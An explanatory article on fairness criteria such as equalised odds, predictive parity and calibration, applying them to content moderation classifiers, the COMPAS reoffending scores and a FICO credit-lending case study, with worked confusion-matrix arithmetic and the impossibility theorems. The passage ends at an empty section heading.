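# Equalised odds, certified fairness and the auditing of moderation models before they sanction people

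## Moderation decisions, groups and the fairness criteria

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and videos may stay on an online platform, and what happens to the people whose content is removed. Machines now make most of these decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is an independent body that reviews what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, takes down or leaves up. Moderation models make mistakes, which may affect one group of people more than another. Algorithmic fairness is the field that tries to define, measure and reduce such differences. Its researchers call the characteristic that separates the groups, such as race, sex or language, the protected attribute.

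After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers argued for about a decade over what makes a test fair to different groups, then largely dropped the subject. It came back in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Most of the fairness criteria in use today date from the years around that report. Their inventors had courts, lenders and universities in mind, so the criteria need some adapting to fit moderation.

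### From labelled examples to a sanction

A moderation model learns from examples that someone has already judged. At TikTok, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), a governance team writes a guideline for each kind of problem, often tens of thousands of words long. Annotators study the guideline and give each video a yes-or-no label, and these labels train the models that run live. TikTok has begun to use larger models offline to do the labelling, so some of the live models' training data now depends on how another model interprets the guidelines. The change cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content and by 85% for inappropriate promotion.

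Even a moderation system that needs no training depends on earlier judgements. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents one that compares each new post with a library of past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels went through double-blind review, and a batch entered the library only when agreement exceeded 95%. This checks that the labels are consistent, but if the moderators all misread the same dialect, they will agree on the wrong labels. The library will then have label bias, meaning that wrong labels are more common for one group than for another.

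Given a new post, the model computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform sets a threshold and flags posts that score above it. The consequences of a flag vary. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 and a classifier for violence and incitement that had two thresholds. Facebook hid comments that scored above the lower threshold from the default view. It deleted comments that scored above the higher one and warned their authors, and an author with one recent violation also lost the right to post for a day.

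A penalty of this kind, which follows a model's decision, is called a sanction. Outside social media, the term also covers fraud investigations and detention. The Oversight Board warns that automated removals can accumulate quickly enough to get an account disabled. This accumulation magnifies differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a platform punishes people at their second removal, and two people each write 50 innocent posts. If the model wrongly removes 1% of one person's posts and 2% of the other's, with each error independent, the doubled error rate nearly triples the chance of a sanction, from about 9% to about 26%.

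A classifier's flag and the final sanction can also differ, so a test of the classifier alone measures sanctions only where nothing else intervenes. In *PinSieve* (2026), a triage system for low-quality content, items below the threshold pass automatically and items above it go to a human reviewer. On Facebook, user reports could bring down a comment that scored below the threshold, and other systems could exempt one that scored above it. Outsiders often have to guess how much of the process is automated. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) inferred this from timing on the social network Bluesky, whose moderators can warn about, hide or take down a post. Labels that appear at scale within seconds are probably automated, while labels that take hours or days suggest a person.

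### Where an audit can step in

An auditor can examine this chain at several points. *Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), proposes checks while developers choose between candidate models, on held-out data before launch, during limited trials, and periodically once the model is in use. Before any model exists, an auditor can also check the training data by comparing labels across groups or asking people who know a dialect to relabel a sample.

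A held-out test runs the finished model on labelled cases it has not seen. It takes few resources and can be done before anyone is sanctioned, but its results depend on the mix of cases. Chen and colleagues tested their labelling models on sets with about as many violating as innocent videos, although only about a tenth of their training videos were violations. Their best labeller for sexually suggestive content found 75.1% of the violations, and 88.5% of its positive labels were right. Those figures imply that it wrongly marked roughly one innocent video in ten. If only one video in ten broke the rule, fewer than half of its positive labels would be right at the same error rates.

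A platform could test a moderation model on the real mix of posts by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Engineers call this "shadow mode", and *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes it for a gateway that manages companies' use of language models. Someone would still have to label a sample of the posts by hand, because live traffic doesn't come with correct labels.

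Once the model is live, an auditor can study actual sanctions and appeals. In one case before the Oversight Board, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and Meta's system then removed every copy it matched. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest, and a sample of removed posts omits violations that the model let through. *PinSieve* addresses this second problem by also sampling items that pass.

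### Counting the errors

Take two groups, A and B, with 1,000 posts each. In group A 100 posts break the rules, and in group B 200 do. The model catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent posts in both groups. A confusion matrix is the table that sorts every case by what it truly was and what the model decided:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating and flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 160 |
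| Violating and missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 40 |
| Innocent and flagged (false positives, FP) | 45 | 40 |
| Innocent and left alone (true negatives, TN) | 855 | 760 |

Four rates come straight from these counts.

- The base rate is the share of a group's posts that truly break the rules, (TP + FN) / all posts: 10% for A and 20% for B.
- The true positive rate is the share of violating posts that the model catches, TP / (TP + FN): 80% for both.
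- The false negative rate is the remainder, FN / (TP + FN): 20% for both.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the model flags, FP / (FP + TN): 5% for both.

The error rate depends on the denominator. The model's 85 wrongful flags are 5% of the innocent posts, 4.25% of all posts and 26% of all flags, and each figure is a correct answer to "how often is it wrong?". Meta publishes two figures, neither of which is a false positive rate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content Meta acted on that violated its policies, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook, so about 9% of actions were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in an earlier quarter at below 0.1% of everything that users produced.

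Real base rates are also far lower than the example's 10% and 20%, which make its 5% false positive rate tolerable. Meta reports a prevalence of 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. With 200 violations among 100,000 posts, the example's model would catch 160 of them and flag 4,990 innocent posts, so only 3% of its flags would be correct.

### The criteria

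In the formulas below, P(flag | A) is the probability that the model flags a post from group A, and P(flag | innocent, A) is the probability that it flags an innocent post from group A.

**Demographic parity** requires the same flag rate in every group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

This criterion addresses the complaint "you act against my group more often than against others". The example fails it because 12.5% of A's posts are flagged, compared with 20% of B's. The example also fails the looser "80% rule" offered by Saleiro and colleagues, which requires the ratio between two groups' rates to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Here it is 0.625.

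*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. First, demographic parity rules out a perfect model, which would flag 10% of A's posts and 20% of B's. Second, it permits careless treatment of one group. If the model kept its 125 flags in group A and flagged 125 of B's posts at random, the flag rates would match, but about 100 of B's flagged posts would be innocent.

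**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, compares like with like. Flag rates must match among violating posts and also among innocent ones:

P(flag | violating, A) = P(flag | violating, B) and P(flag | innocent, A) = P(flag | innocent, B)

Equalised odds addresses the complaint "I did the same as someone in the other group, and my chance of a flag was different". The example, with rates of 80% and 5%, satisfies this criterion, as does a perfect model. The same paper also gives a method for adjusting an imperfect model until it complies.

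**Equal opportunity** keeps only half of this. It picks one true class, *y*, and equalises the rate of correct decisions within it:

P(correct decision | *y*, A) = P(correct decision | *y*, B)

This criterion addresses complaints only from members of that class, such as "we broke no rule, and you still flag us more than other innocent people". The example meets the criterion for either class.

**Predictive parity** starts from the flag and asks how often it is right:

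P(violating | flag, A) = P(violating | flag, B)

Members of A can object that a flag against one of them is weaker evidence than a flag against a member of B. This objection concerns precision, the share of flags that are correct, computed for each group. In the example, precision is 64% for A (80 of 125 flags) and 80% for B (160 of 200). A moderator who acts on every flag will therefore be wrong 36% of the time about A and 20% of the time about B, even though innocent members of both groups run the same risk of being flagged. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, since the model's error rates are identical for the two groups.

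**Calibration** applies the same idea to the score before any threshold. For every score *s*:

P(violating | score = *s*, A) = P(violating | score = *s*, B) = *s*

Calibration addresses the complaint that "your 70% means something different for us". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome frequency in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require that frequency to equal the score. They argue on practical grounds that if a score means different things for two groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

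Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. In the example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every flagged post scores either 0.6 or 0.85. Group A has 105 posts at 0.6, of which 63 are violations, and 20 at 0.85, of which 17 are. Group B has 40 at 0.6, with 24 violations, and 160 at 0.85, with 136. The flagged scores are calibrated, because in both groups 60% of the posts at 0.6 and 85% of those at 0.85 are violations. (The missed violations also fit if 400 of A's unflagged posts and all 800 of B's score 0.05 and the rest score zero.) Yet a flag is right 64% of the time for A and 80% for B, because most of A's flagged posts score 0.6 and most of B's score 0.85.

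Both Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, some of the criteria cannot hold at the same time. Other numbers that meet those conditions would therefore also produce gaps.

**Individual fairness** does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that for any two people (or posts) *x* and *y*

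D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

M(*x*) is the model's probability distribution over outcomes for *x*, D is a distance between two such distributions, and d measures how different *x* and *y* are for the task. The rule addresses the complaint that "someone just like me got a different decision". D can be the difference between the two flag probabilities when the only outcomes are flag and no flag. If two posts tell the same joke in two dialects and a sensible judge would put them 0.05 apart, flag probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 break the rule because they differ by 0.5.

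Dwork and colleagues call access to the similarity measure d one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Hard thresholds are also a problem, because two nearly identical comments can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that one is certain to stay up and the other is certain to come down. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this near-identity to measure how deletion affects people's later behaviour. Dwork and colleagues avoid the abrupt change at the threshold by letting the classifier decide partly at random. The confusion matrix above doesn't help with either problem, because it doesn't record which posts resemble each other.

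Choosing among the fairness criteria requires a view of what people deserve. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) make these views explicit by separating what a person receives from what that person deserves. Demographic parity assumes that everyone deserves the same outcome, while equalised odds assumes that the true label determines what each person deserves. For a moderation model, the "true label" is an annotator's judgement under the platform's rules, so equalised odds is only as fair as that judgement.

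### When the positive class is the bad one

In statistics, a "positive" is whatever the model looks for, good or bad. Much of the fairness literature, however, uses the term for a good outcome. Hardt and colleagues call the positive class "advantaged", as with people who repay their loans or students who are admitted. A false negative in lending is a creditworthy person who doesn't get a loan. In moderation, a positive is a flag, which harms the person flagged. The false positive rate therefore measures how often people are wrongly sanctioned, and the false negative rate measures how often abuse or fraud stays up, leaving others unprotected.

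An auditor who copies the equal opportunity formula from lending without changing the class it applies to will test the wrong thing. With "violating" as the positive class, equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, which guarantees only that rule-breakers in both groups are equally likely to be caught. If the model began to flag 15% of B's innocent posts, or 120 instead of 40, it would still satisfy the copied formula. To protect innocent authors, the auditor has to apply equal opportunity to the innocent posts, where it means equal false positive rates.

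As a rule of thumb, Saleiro and colleagues suggest looking first at false positives when an intervention punishes people, as with housing inspections that end in fines, and at false negatives when it helps them, as with housing assistance for people at risk of homelessness. Moderation both punishes a post's author and protects the people who would have read it or been its victims. Classifier thresholds trade false positives against false negatives. The Oversight Board reports that after the October 2023 attack on Israel, Meta lowered the thresholds for several of its classifiers to catch more violations, and removed a great deal of harmless content as a result. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Other things being equal, a lower threshold for one region produces higher true and false positive rates there than elsewhere, which departs from equalised odds by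 design.

Measuring only one type of error can make a badly served group look well served. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five openly available systems on written test cases in eleven languages. They counted the harmless look-alikes of hate speech that each system flagged and the hateful statements without slurs or insults that it missed. A keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases in English and none in Hindi. Judged by false positives alone, it treated Hindi speakers best. But the Hindi cases were in Latin script and the list's Hindi words were in Devanagari, so it matched nothing and missed 100% of the hateful cases. Qwen3Guard 8B, a recent model built to screen requests to chatbots, showed a milder form of this pattern. In Hindi it flagged fewer harmless cases (19.9%) and missed more hateful ones (77.1%) than in any other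 language.

A model can also make both errors often in the same language. PolyGuard, another of the five, flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of the Arabic hate, more than in any language but Hindi. All three authors work for or advise a company that sells systems of the kind they favour, so they have a stake in the matter. Their harmless cases are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would not see error rates this high. Neither point changes the arithmetic of the Hindi result, because a system that never flags anything in a language has a false positive rate of zero in that language.

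### Authors and targets

So far, "group A's posts" could mean either posts that members of A wrote or posts about A. Researchers on toxic language use "bias" for problems with both, and *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reviews them together. Models treat the mere mention of certain groups as a sign of toxicity, and separately they are biased against African American English.

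The bias about targets comes from word counts. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains that if "Muslims" and "Islam" appear mostly in comments annotators marked as Islamophobic, a model will learn to associate the words themselves with toxicity. A neutral post about a mosque then gets too high a toxicity score, whoever wrote it. The bias about authors comes from how people write. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) says that dialect bias causes speech by Black authors to be suppressed more often, whatever they are writing about. Reclaimed slurs involve both biases, because the author belongs to the group the word names. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four models, two of them commercial services, judged harmless uses of such words correctly only 18% to 40% of the time.

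A model can treat groups of authors equally and still protect the groups they attack unequally. In the example, let A and B be groups of authors. Suppose half of the violating posts from each group attack a third group, C, and the other half attack a fourth, D, and the model catches 90% of the attacks on C and 70% of those on D. It still catches 80% of A's violations (45 + 35 of 100) and 80% of B's (90 + 70 of 200), so equalised odds still holds for authors. But the model misses 30% of the attacks on D, three times the share it misses for C. Base rates also differ among targets. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) notes that different identity groups do not receive equal amounts of toxic comment.

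The two kinds of group also require different data. An auditor can usually identify the target from the post. The author's race or first language is seldom recorded, so researchers estimate it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing* used a model, trained on 60 million tweets, that gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English or some other variety. Every group error rate computed that way reflects the mistakes of both the dialect model and the moderation model under test.

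## COMPAS: equal error rates against equal predictive value

In the two-group moderation example, both groups had the same error rates, but a flag was right more often for B than for A. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns roughly the opposite pattern in COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program courts use to predict reoffending. Its seller, then called Northpointe, is now Equivant. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, judges consult such scores when deciding bail and sometimes when sentencing, and parole boards use them too. Jails also still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* checks its scores against inmates' misconduct in New Mexico.

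### ProPublica's figures

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method behind the 2016 story. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them again within two years, following Northpointe's own guide, which says the score predicts a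 new offence within two years. They didn't count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

For the error rates, ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214, and treated any score above low as a flag. The counts for the two largest groups were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
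| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Share of flags that were right** | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| **Base rate** | 51.4% | 39.4% |

News coverage in 2016 focused on the false positive rate, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

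Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought too low, doesn't remove the gap. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as flags, the false positive rate is 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal history don't explain all of the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

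### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong test. It argued that people reading a score need it to mean the same thing for everyone, and that a flag was correct about equally often in both groups. ProPublica's own table supports this, showing that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Other critics made the same argument about each of the ten scores separately, and Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race.

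The rates matched less closely among defendants rated low. From ProPublica's counts, 35% of the Black defendants in this group were rearrested, compared with 29% of the white defendants. The claim that a score means the same for everyone also failed when women were compared with men. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, so a judge who took the score at face value would have been too harsh on women.

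On race, though, both sides had their numbers right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says. They were measuring different things, and a short piece of algebra shows why the two measures could not agree.

### Chouldechova's identity

In a group of N people or posts with base rate p, pN are actual positives (reoffenders or violating posts) and (1 − p)N are not. PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, the chance that a flag is right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

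The model catches every positive case except the ones that it misses:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

PPV is TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives the number of wrong flags that come with each batch of right ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If flags are right 80% of the time, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Finally, the false positive rate divides the wrong flags by the number of innocent cases:

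FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N)

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third, N cancels and leaves

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

This holds regardless of how the model works or what it predicts. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only term that can differ between them is p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is a positive case. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

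In the moderation example, group A had 100 violations among 1,000 posts and group B had 200. Suppose the platform now insists that a flag be right 80% of the time in both groups, and that the model still catch 80% of violations in both. Then:

- For A, FPR = 0.1/0.9 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.2%.
- For B, FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 5%.

Counting the posts gives the same result. In group A, the model correctly flags 80 violations and wrongly flags 20 of 900 innocent posts. In group B, it correctly flags 160 violations and wrongly flags 40 of 800 innocent posts. Because the platform made its flags equally reliable, with 80% correct in each group, an innocent post from B is 2.25 times as likely to be taken down as one from A.

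The identity can also be used to split the gap ProPublica found into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants, which reduces the gap by a factor of 0.85. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been right equally often, Black defendants who were not rearrested would still have been 63% more likely to be flagged than white defendants who were not rearrested.

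Chouldechova describes three possible trade-offs. A court could keep PPV and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ, but in Broward COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. It could keep PPV and false negative rates equal and accept unequal false positive rates. Or it could equalise both error rates, for example with a different cut-off for each group, and accept that flags are correct more often in one group than in the other. She thinks the third option may be the best in at least some cases.

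### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, which need no cut-off. They ask for three things:

- **Calibration within groups:** a score of 0.7 means 70% in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of innocent people is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of positive cases is the same in both groups.

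The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. If base rates are equal, even an uninformative model can meet all three by giving everyone the base rate as a score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish one defendant from another. With perfect prediction, every negative case scores 0 and every positive case scores 1.

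The idea of the proof is to add up all the scores in a group. If the scores are calibrated, ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute 7 to the total and include 7 positive cases. The same is true at every other score, so the total for the group equals its number of positive cases, and the average score equals the base rate p. Now let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of positive cases. Then

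(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In the moderation example, group A gives x = (1 − y)/9 and group B gives x = (1 − y)/4. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If violating posts instead average 0.7 in both groups, innocent posts must average about 0.03 in A and 0.075 in B.

The theorem also rules out a case that the identity allows. A model that never flags an innocent post has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates. If it also misses 20% of violations in both groups, it satisfies predictive parity and equalised odds without predicting perfectly. But its low scores are not calibrated, because 2.2% of the posts left up in A and 4.8% of those in B would be violations.

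Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Allowing a small tolerance therefore doesn't remove the conflict unless a platform is already close to one of these exceptions. Replacing the model with people doesn't remove it either, since the theorem covers any way of assigning scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) widens the analysis to every finite checklist of fairness criteria, and cites earlier proofs that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

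### Which criterion should govern a sanction

The theorems show that someone has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive value, but they don't settle which one. The case for equal error rates starts with people who have done nothing wrong. They can't change their group's base rate and, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe of the negative class, have done nothing to warrant a higher score. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in penalty between innocent members of the two groups is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a flag that added 30 days in jail would give Black defendants who were not rearrested 6.4 more days on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

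Equal predictive value can also coexist with flags that are mostly wrong. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, and ProPublica found that a flag on it was right 21% of the time for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. By Northpointe's standard this is fairly even treatment, but about four in five flags were wrong in each group, and the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows more generally that where only 2–5% of defendants are rearrested for violence before trial, a flag as strong as COMPAS's is wrong more often than right. Rescaling the scores without changing how they rank defendants won't fix this.

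Corbett-Davies and Goel nevertheless think error rates are a poor guide to discrimination. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose a judge detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent rearrest. A detained person with a 30% risk has a 70% chance of being a false positive, and a group with more people at that level will have more false positives, even though the judge holds everyone to the same standard. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants, so one would expect a single threshold to produce a gap in false positive rates.

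Error rates can change for reasons unrelated to fair treatment, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Discrimination happens at the margin, where a court detains one person and releases another who is equally risky, but error rates average over everybody, including people far from the threshold. Suppose 1,000 defendants from one group would not reoffend and a court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then arrest 500 more people from that group for minor drug offences. The court releases them all, and none reoffends. The false positive rate drops to 20%, although no one is better off.

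Forcing the rates to match also does harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that, starting from a 25% threshold, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates in Broward is to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its argument only works this way round.) Some white defendants would then go to jail at a risk the court had thought acceptable, and some Black defendants above the original threshold would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the harm from these releases would fall mostly on Black communities, because most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows.

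Another way to equalise false positive rates is to make the predictions worse. Blurring the scores of Black defendants by lumping high-risk and low-risk people together equalised the rates only once those scores were barely better than chance. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already found in the Broward data that the trade-off between public safety and the usual fairness criteria can be large.

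Northpointe's defence has the same weakness, because predictive value is also an average over everyone above the threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that requiring equal predictive value can lead to very bad decisions. With a model trained on ProPublica's data, and for one weighting of the costs and benefits, the best policy that met this requirement detained white defendants above a risk of 27% and everyone else above a risk of 5%. The second group has the higher base rate, so its flags tend to be right more often, and the policy equalises predictive value by detaining many low-risk people from that group.

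Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that the popular fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative by every measure considered.

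The single-threshold rule treats an error as equally harmful for everyone, but Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds might be justified if detention did more damage in one group. The argument that a community bears both the harms and the benefits also applies poorly to moderation, where the people protected by a removal often belong to a different group from the person who wrote the post. The rule's most serious weakness is that it depends on accurate risk estimates.

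For a sanction, the false positive rate still matters because it measures how often innocent people are punished. A gap in that rate between groups is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model applied a double standard. To test for one, an auditor has to compare people of equal risk on either side of the threshold. Neither comparison shows whether using the model was better than not using it. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced. Using its scores in sentencing was associated with less confinement for both Black and white defendants, but also with a wider gap between them.

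### Arrests are not crimes

All of these figures measure reoffending by rearrest. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many false positives may therefore be people who reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, the comparison between groups can mislead.

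A made-up case shows how. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group reoffend. A model flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. But police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group, which they watch closely, and 60% in the second, whether or not the model flagged them. An auditor who has only the arrest records would see this:

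| | Closely watched group | Less watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 34% |
| Share of flags that were right | 62% | 47% |

The model appears to fail both tests and to be biased against the group that police watch less. If police in Broward watched Black defendants more closely, this effect alone would make ProPublica's gap in false positive rates too small. A score built from past arrests could have the opposite problem and overstate the risk of the closely watched group. We can't tell from the records alone how much of each problem is present, and the same difficulty arises with moderation data when annotators misjudge one group's posts.

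Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, arguing that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so the difference in base rates that the defence of COMPAS depends on is unproven. Using three methods that compare Black defendants with otherwise similar people, they estimate that race raised the average risk score by 12% to 19%. They also trained a simple model on the data as a stand-in for COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the new model's predictions.

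When they forced such a model to satisfy demographic parity, its accuracy fell by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. They reply that this is accuracy at predicting arrests, and that losing some of it matters little if arrests are biased. That seems right, but it leaves unknown how much the loss matters. Under the constraint, false positives rose from 107 to 250 among Black people and from 124 to 171 among everyone else, while false negatives almost vanished. They take this to mean that low-risk people would hardly ever be rated high-risk. By their own definitions, it means that high-risk people would hardly ever be rated low-risk, and that the model reached parity by wrongly flagging more people in both groups.

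The ProPublica file also contains a data-processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied the two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. They dropped people assessed too late for a full two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. The file therefore contains too many reoffenders, which inflates the base rates and the share of flags that were right. The error does not affect the false positive rates, which count only people who were not rearrested, so it distorts the figures in Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's main finding. Researchers still use the file to test new methods. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses it to test a method that enforces predictive parity, and none of the filters it lists removes the surplus reoffenders.

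## Credit scores: adjusting a model to satisfy equalised odds

The COMPAS dispute showed that a court, lender or platform usually has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper, which proposed equalised odds, gave a method for getting equal error rates from an existing model. The method leaves the model as it is and changes some of its decisions afterwards, which researchers call post-processing. The paper's case study applies it to credit scores.

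### Five ways to grant a loan

The data were 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The paper calls them FICO scores, after the scores that US lenders widely use. A person counted as a defaulter if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The positive class is people who did not default, so the true positive rate is the share of non-defaulters who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one.

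Hardt and his co-authors imagined a lender that breaks even on a person with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For such a lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a reliable borrower. They then worked out the most profitable way to lend under five rules:

| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, no fairness rule | Sets each group's cut-off where 82% don't default | 100% |
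| Single threshold | Uses one cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accepts the same share of reliable borrowers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Also accepts the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accepts the same share of each group | 69.8% |

The single threshold cost the lender almost nothing, but under it reliable Black borrowers were much less likely to get a loan than reliable white or Asian borrowers. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to get one. Equal opportunity gave reliable borrowers in each group the same chance of a loan, and it cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

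Equalised odds cost the lender much more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity the lender could still use that extra accuracy. Under equalised odds it had to treat everyone as if the scores predicted default no better than they did for the worst-predicted group. It therefore lent more cautiously, and reliable borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

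The profit figures are best read as illustrations. At the common cut-off of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on any one new loan was about 2%. The paper used the higher figure because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

### The adjustment step by step

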